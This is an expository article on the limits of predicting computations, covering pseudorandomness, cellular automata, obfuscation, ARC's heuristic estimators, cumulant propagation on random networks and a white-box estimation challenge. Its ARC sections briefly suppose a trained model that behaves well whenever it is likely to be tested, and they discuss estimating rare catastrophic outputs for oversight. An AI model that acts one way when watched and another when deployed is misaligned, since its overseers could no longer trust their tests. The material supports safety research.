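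Blum and Micali built a generator whose output is unpredictable if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. An ordinary computer can easily compute gˣ mod p for a large prime p, but has no known efficient way to recover x from the result. The generator applies a function of this kind repeatedly and outputs one bit from each value, in reverse order. The order matters because a forecaster could easily compute forwards from one value to the next, but not backwards. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could efficiently predict the next bit better than chance could efficiently compute discrete logarithms.

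Other sequences look random but lack this protection. The rule xᵢ₊₁ = axᵢ + b mod n produces well-mixed numbers for suitable a, b and n, but Blum and Micali cite Plumstead's proof that an observer can infer the sequence without knowing a, b or n. So a forecaster's failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that there isn't one.

These results rest on unproved assumptions. Goldreich explains that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are quick to evaluate but can't be efficiently inverted on more than a negligible share of random cases. Their existence would imply that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough, since the hard inputs could be rare. Assumptions about particular problems can also turn out to be wrong. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December,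 Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Pseudorandomness makes many summaries of a string of bits predictable while making the individual bits unpredictable. Counting the ones in 10,000 bits is a fast test, so the count must have almost the same distribution as it would for fair coin flips. A forecaster can be about 95% confident that the count will be between 4,900 and 5,100.

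### Computational irreducibility

Cryptographers design their generators to be unpredictable. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that many natural systems with simple rules are unpredictable too. He calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255. Some rules have large shortcuts. In one of his examples, 20 steps are enough to work out the result of a million steps, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. For other rules, he sees no significant shortcut.

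Wolfram (1985) argues in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that universal systems have no general shortcut for predicting their behavior. A shortcut would require a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. But a universal system can carry out any computation if it starts in the right state, and no computer is more sophisticated than that.

This is again a worst-case argument, since it applies to starting states that encode hard computations, and Wolfram accepts that the known constructions are arcane. His main evidence that irreducibility is common is that scientists can study many systems only by simulation. That is suggestive, but sequences such as Plumstead's also look patternless until someone finds the pattern. Irreducibility also concerns only exact prediction, so a fast forecaster might still be right about an irreducible system 80% of the time.

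### Coarse-graining

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people rarely need to know a system's exact state. They divide a row of cells into blocks of N and replace each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed table P. The coarse-graining succeeds if some simpler or smaller automaton B satisfies

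P(A run for N·t steps) = B run for t steps from P(start)

for every starting row of the original automaton A. The user can then summarise the start and run B, and never has to run A. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures include rule 30, which produces random-looking patterns. They don't know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

Rule 146 also looks random and may be irreducible, although nobody had proved it. Grouping its cells into blocks of three, and making each coarse cell black only if all three are black, turns it into rule 128. Under rule 128 a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from both ends. A forecaster can tell at once how long a large black region in rule 146 will last.

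This forecast is exact, but it may not be very informative. If each starting cell is set by a fair coin flip, a coarse cell is black after one coarse step only if nine particular cells all started black, a 1 in 512 chance. After two coarse steps, the chance is 1 in 32,768. So "not all black" is nearly always the right answer, and a forecaster who knew only the base rate would do almost as well as the exact forecast.

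For rule 110, which is universal, the simplification to an elementary rule is even less informative. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it, so coarse cells that record only whether this pattern is present all become white after one step and stay white. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this simplification is trivial.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed a universal automaton with 14 colours and left part of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases, they could reduce the automaton to a four-colour one in which nothing ever changes. The reduced version shows where three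 kinds of lasting structure are and omits everything more complicated.

A simple construction proves that a universal system can have parts that are easy to predict. Each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, which makes the whole system universal, and the digits follow rule 128, which is easy to predict. However, only some tables P work for a given automaton, and the summaries they produce may not answer the user's question.

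### Chaotic systems

Wolfram distinguishes chaos, which limits prediction when the starting conditions are not completely known, from irreducibility, which limits it even when they are. Simulating a chaotic system from exactly known starting conditions still takes extra computation, because the computer must keep more and more digits.

Applying the rule x → 4x(1 − x) repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1 roughly doubles small errors at each step, so a starting value accurate to 15 decimal places gives almost no information about the value after about 50 steps. Following the sequence for a million steps takes about a million binary digits of precision. But for almost every starting value, a third of the values in the sequence are below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster can therefore give a 1/3 probability that the value at step 1,000 is below 0.25, which is calibrated but has no resolution.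 It can also forecast with near certainty that about 333,000 of the first million values will be below 0.25.

Gases behave similarly. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, although engineers can still predict the air's pressure and temperature. Averages are harder to forecast if a system can settle into more than one kind of long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider a chaotic system with two attractors, regions that trajectories approach and then stay near. A coarse description can record which attractor a trajectory circles and leave out the details of its path. If the averages differ between the two attractors, the forecaster first has to predict which one the trajectory will circle.

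### Obfuscated programs

In the worst case, obfuscation removes the advantage a forecaster might expect from reading the target's code or weights instead of seeing only its inputs and outputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time observer could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible, according to a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which works on estimating the behaviour of neural networks from their weights.

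Suppose one program never crashes and another crashes only on a secret 128-bit input, s. Obfuscation can hide the difference. The proof uses a third program that stores a 256-bit string y, runs a pseudorandom generator with its input as the seed, and crashes if the output equals y.

1. If y is random, almost certainly no input produces it, because 2^128 seeds can reach only a tiny fraction of the 2^256 possible strings. The program then never crashes, so once scrambled it looks the same as the safe program.
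2. If y is instead the generator's output on s, the program crashes on s. An observer who noticed this change in y would be distinguishing the generator's output from coin flips, which no efficient observer can do.

So no efficient observer can tell the scrambled safe program from the scrambled dangerous one. If half of all programs contain such a trap, an efficient forecaster can do no better than assign each program a 50% chance of having an input that crashes it, even with the full code. Random testing doesn't help, since each run has a 1 in 2^128 chance of hitting s. The crash rate on random inputs is easy to forecast, because it is practically zero for both programs.

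The ARC researcher concludes that if someone could obfuscate a neural network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to watch networks as they train. The argument is about deliberate obfuscation and is not evidence that ordinary training has the same effect.

### Whether the question depends on every step

A low-compute forecast is more likely to be informative when the answer depends only on a summary of the computation rather than on every step. One way to check is to imagine changing a single bit partway through. The next bit of a pseudorandom generator would flip about half the time, so a user should expect a forecast to do little better than the base rate unless someone knows a shortcut. The rule xᵢ₊₁ = axᵢ + b mod n has a shortcut because two steps combine into a single step of the same form, so about 20 doublings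 give the millionth value. A crash rate over 10,000 inputs would barely change, so a low-compute forecast of it has a much better chance of being informative.

The answers to some yes-or-no questions about a computation's overall outcome still depend on every step. One example is whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will eventually die out. Wolfram pointed out in 1985 that, for a universal automaton, no algorithm can answer this question for every starting pattern.

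## The theory of heuristic estimators

An engineer would normally measure how often a program crashes by running it on random inputs and counting the crashes. Mathematicians often estimate quantities like this by reasoning from the structure of the problem instead, treating its parts as unrelated unless they know of a connection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that estimates a computation's average output from its code or weights. Nobody has yet built one that works in general.

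### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard. But if the two events are independent, the probability is 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs of twin primes below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests there are infinitely many.

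The presumption of independence means multiplying the two probabilities because nobody knows of a connection between them. It can fail completely. The same reasoning predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes up to N that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

For twin primes, the known corrections are milder. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime other than 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies its chance of being prime by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together, these factors multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

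The probabilities in such arguments cover only part of the uncertainty, so anyone who used them as forecasts would sometimes be certain of something false. They account for chance variation. For example, the basic estimate is about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or three would not be surprising. They don't account for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the basic argument gives a 100% probability that a solution in positive whole numbers exists, but there is none. Any solution would generate larger ones through an algebraic identity, and closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so it was badly wrong to treat large and small solutions as independent.

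Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously. The figure measures how often a convincing argument can be found, not how often its conclusion is true.

The presumption fails in the same way on a tiny circuit. Suppose an estimator gives each random input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, and multiplies the probabilities of the two inputs at every AND gate. For the circuit "x AND x" it gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2 because the output always equals x. The estimator should move to 1/2 once someone points out that both inputs are the same bit. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a slightly larger example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). The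 estimator gives 1/16 instead of 1/8 because it counts x₂ twice. Tracking every such overlap in a circuit with billions of gates would take too much computation, so the estimator needs advice about which ones matter.

The presumption also lets us estimate probabilities that sampling can't. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, and no computer could try enough inputs to check whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

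### What an estimator should satisfy

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and has no opinion until the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and always return a best guess, G(Y | Π). It would revise the guess as people add arguments. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- Constants: the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
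- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
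- Presumption of independence: if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal, and in 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Even linearity rules out some simple estimators, such as one that always picks the midpoint of the range that proofs allow. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. This estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Estimating A and B at 1/2 each and presuming they are independent gives 1/4 to each product, and those estimates add up to 1.

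The list does not require that new arguments always improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who selects true arguments for the purpose can usually mislead the estimator.

A heuristic estimator should respond directly to the arguments it is given. Logical inductors, the market-like forecasters described earlier, instead learn which methods have predicted well in the past. A logical inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone presented the argument above, though it could eventually learn to give weight to arguments of that kind.

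### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Calculating all twenty digits gives the exact sum, 78.

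Before calculating a digit, the estimator should not expect its estimate to rise or to fall, since otherwise it should have moved already. The property called iterated estimation expresses this. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator given only the digit of √101 estimates 90.5, and the expected value of its estimate after it is given the next digit should also be 90.5.

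Error orthogonality extends this to estimates of other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π, then for any X and Y

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of another quantity X from arguments that the estimator had already used for Y. If the estimator's estimate of the product were positive, then according to the estimator, its estimate of Y would tend to be too low when its estimate of X is high. It could then improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X.

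Neither property implies calibration, because both compare an estimator's estimates with each other rather than with outcomes. An estimator that is certain there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes can satisfy iterated estimation, because before it considers even numbers, it predicts that its estimate will stay the same. An estimator might also satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current one.

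Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also tried a version based on actual errors. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0, where the average is over a stated distribution of problems. Accuracy with respect to every predictor in a set is called multiaccuracy, and the regularity lemma guarantees it approximately. If X = 1, the condition means that the estimates are right on average, and if X = f(Y), it means that the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates.

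A calibrated forecaster meets both of these conditions, but a forecaster can meet both without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% equally often, and the events happen 20%, 30% and 100% of the time. The observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by +10, −20 and +10 points, which average zero. These errors also cancel when weighted by the forecasts, since 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. But each of the three probabilities is wrong by at least ten points.

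Accuracy was also hard to achieve. One test problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated, normally distributed variables. Combining simple estimates of this average into an accurate one by linear regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The regularity lemma's procedure derives its corrections from runs of the target, but here the target is too hard to compute.

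The other problem was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the total. For random grids, the regression that combines them subtracts a multiple of the estimate based on the total, so it can give a negative answer for a grid with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the one based on the total avoids this, but the resulting estimate is not accurate in the sense above. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that accuracy was probably the wrong way to formalise unpredictable errors, and left open how to formalise them instead.

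### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output at least as well as sampling does. The motivation is AI safety. Suppose a developer has a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each output of an AI model as catastrophic or not. The developer could search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to produce such outputs less often. Both steps require estimating how often catastrophic outputs occur. If the rate is one in a billion, a million tests will probably find none, but a widely used model might receive a billion inputs.

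ARC's example of how structure helps is a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, though a reliable estimate needs somewhat more because a million runs would produce only about one hit per condition. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

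ARC also suggests using one model to forecast another. Suppose a developer trusts a slow model but not a fast one trained for the same task. Given an argument for why the two agree on the training data, a heuristic estimator could use the fast model's internal calculations on a new input to estimate what the slow model would output. That might be safer than assuming the models still agree on unfamiliar inputs.

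### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a string of random bits x. The estimator has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator:

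- takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- has an average squared error over random contexts, E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²], of at most ε²·E_c[Var_x M(c, x)];
- is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives exactly this expected squared error, so a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 100 runs.

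The explanation describes structure that the estimator could not find in the time allowed, such as which inputs a network ignores. ARC's first version of the principle had no context, so the explanation could state the average for the estimator to copy. A random context c prevents this, because the explanation has to be written before c is drawn. With a 100-bit context there are 2^100 different averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the parameters. The error bound applies only on average over contexts, because a context might encode an arbitrary program, and no explanation written in advance could help with the worst context.

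ARC uses a circuit with 100 input bits to explain why a mechanistic estimator should be able to match sampling. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. An estimator that can identify the relevant bits can get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can count those and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. This modest improvement is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general.

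Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs take, the error bound allows errors of up to about 10⁻¹¹, so estimates of zero or ten million times the true value would both pass. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have a lot of structure, but the principle itself does not imply this.

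### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition, although the conjecture depends on it. Without this condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle. According to an ARC researcher's 2026 overview, the working rule is that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

Suppose there is a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs tested. A sampling estimate would be 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs, because the tests give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network always returns 1, this answer is almost as wrong as possible. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist in that case, and that the estimator should change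 its answer only when given one. ARC is this strict because training might produce a model that behaves well whenever someone is likely to test it.

The rule can also give much better estimates than sampling. In an example from the 2026 overview, each number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1. Sampling then puts the average score at 0.04. An estimator that presumes the scores are balanced and independent divides the sum of the 1,000 scores by 2^30 instead of 1,000, which gives almost exactly zero. If the presumption is right, the estimator's typical error is about a thousand times smaller than sampling's. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance in the long run, and according to the overview, their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

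ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but it says its researchers agree well enough on what counts to guide their work and can test any particular method against sampling. So far they have mostly used cumulant propagation, which passes averages, correlations and similar statistics from layer to layer. But nobody can prove or refute the general principle while one of its conditions is informal.

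### Whether explanations exist

ARC's belief that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of pi's digits were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not find a proof.

Some coincidences need no explanation, because there are so many possible statements that a few unlikely ones will be true by chance. Jacob Hilton of ARC proposes to account for this using the statement's length. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true without any reason. The principle applies when such coincidences are much more common than that.

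The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is around e^(−1024), so a circuit in which none do presumably has some special structure.

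The conjecture is that some fast program can recognise such structure when given a reasonably short piece of advice. The program must accept every circuit with the property when given the right advice, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. If 99% were replaced by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense, and change direction, if the conjecture fails.

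Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They prove that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. A surprising pattern in the outputs of such a network would then be a coincidence that needs an explanation.

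David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he gives the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

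### Whether anyone can find them

A forecaster can't use an explanation that takes too long to find, even if it exists. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the difficulty of finding explanations as the most likely main technical risk, because it saw no simple reason to expect the search to be feasible.

ARC's proposed solution is to build the explanation while the network trains. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, an explaining algorithm sees the random choices made during training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as the training itself, the developer would pay for roughly two training runs. The explanation could then be used for any number of questions. ARC also offers this as an answer to obfuscation, because an observer of the whole process could record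 each piece of structure as it formed, before anything hid it. Matolcsi notes that a company may only be adding further training to a model it built years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask it to start again from scratch.

Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever it is tested, it has assumed what it was supposed to check. He saw no clear way to decide which facts to allow. The explaining algorithm might also waste computation. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search for the best explanation could get stuck working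 out the theory of gravity that connects them.

An ARC researcher replied in the comments in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to learn from data only facts about the inputs. For example, if a chess program usually loses after losing its queen, the estimator should be able to deduce how much less often it wins. The method would favor simple facts about inputs, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", over claims like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would no longer include unimportant details, because the estimator would work them out when it had more time. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line but, as the researcher acknowledged, makes the goal more ambitious.

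Matolcsi estimated about a 0% chance that the full plan will work, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. The plan in the 2026 overview is to monitor training, turn the structure found there into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and converting it into advice, and continued failure to do so "will be a huge red flag".

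## Tests of heuristic estimators on neural networks

A network with random weights is the easiest place to test a heuristic estimator, because its weights are independent and training has not added structure that the estimator could miss. On wide, shallow random networks, ARC's main method estimates average outputs with much less compute than sampling. However, its errors grow with depth, and researchers have run few tests on trained networks.

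### Cumulant propagation

In most of these tests, the estimator predicts the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n grid of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. The usual activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of layers.

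Cumulant propagation calculates statistics of the numbers at each layer from the statistics at the layer before, without running the network on any input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. The version that tracks only means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the list of means μ is all zeros and the covariance matrix Σ is the identity matrix.
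2. At a weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution.
3. At a ReLU, treat each incoming number as normally distributed with the mean and variance just calculated, and work out the mean and variance of the result. For a standard normal input, the mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. To get the covariance of two different neurons, multiply their old covariance by the probability that the first input is positive and by the probability that the second is.
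4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the final means.

All the error comes from step 3. Its covariance rule is a good approximation when the correlation is small. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the rule gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025, and the exact answer is 0.0258. The algorithm calculates variances separately, because using this rule for a neuron's covariance with itself would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341.

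Assuming that a neuron's input is normally distributed also causes errors. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, and a neuron in the second layer receives z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Since z has mean 0 and variance 0.682, the average of ReLU(z) would be 0.329 if z were normal, but the true average is 0.282. One reason is that z is zero a quarter of the time, when x₁ and x₂ are both negative.

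Higher-order cumulants correct for this. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order cumulants are its covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. In the example, the third cumulant is zero by symmetry, and the leading correction from the fourth moves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

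These corrections are smaller in wider networks, because each neuron adds up more terms and, by the central limit theorem, the total is closer to normal. If z were the sum of 128 independent differences like the one above, the same correction would change the estimate by only about 0.04%. The higher orders also take a lot of computation to track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates because the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

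### Results on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that cumulant propagation needs less compute than sampling on wide random networks. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of width n, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each taking time of order n², for a total of order n²/ε². Cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², which is less by a factor of n.

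The theorem assumes that the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and that the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended. The theorem bounds only the average error over random choices of the weights, not the error on any particular network.

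If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. From the third order on, it can store the highest-order cumulants in factored form, which reduces its running time from order nᴷ⁺¹ to order nᴷ. Sampling would need nᴷ runs for the same accuracy, taking time of order nᴷ⁺², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of order n². The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number, so the algorithm often has to be more accurate than the user asked.

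The experiments used ReLU networks and estimated the true averages from about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, was only 1 to 10 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Cumulant propagation's advantage was generally smaller in seconds than in operations, apparently because parts of the code were slow.

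The estimators' advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At third order, doubling the depth would then multiply the error by eight, while sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe a better algorithm could avoid this growth, but they don't have one.

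The results on rare events are more relevant to ARC's plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. The third-order estimator used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs is of little use for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695, since the event usually won't occur in any of them. The estimator's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million.

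Cumulant propagation beat every alternative for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. One alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the neuron's input and extrapolated from a normal distribution. Another also estimated the third cumulant by sampling. The second alternative did better than the first, which suggests that third-order cumulants help with rare events. It did worse than cumulant propagation, so the weights gave better values for those cumulants here than samples did. For still rarer events, no method was much better than always answering zero.

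Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They trained a network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimator's bias persists across training steps, while sampling errors vary and partly cancel.

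### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output for normally distributed inputs. The program may use any method, including sampling, within a limit on arithmetic operations. The score is the mean squared error on the final layer multiplied by the share of that limit used, so lower is better. Shares below a minimum (10% in Phase 2) count as the minimum.

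| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) explains that the organisers made the networks four times deeper for Phase 1 and raised the budget to match.

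The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, as the organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains why the analytic methods struggled. An error in one layer's estimated means passes to the next layer at almost full strength, so errors build up over 32 layers. Higher-order cumulants helped little at this depth. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory. Corrections partway through the network often made the estimates worse, because errors from different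 layers had been partly cancelling each other.

Part of the error in the analytic estimates was a consistent bias. One contestant found that multiplying the estimates from covariance propagation by 0.992 cut their mean squared error to about a third. This matched the accuracy of tracking all the third-order cumulants, with 1/500 of the compute. The correction resembles recalibration, since it uses past errors to adjust a forecaster's estimates without new information about the current case.

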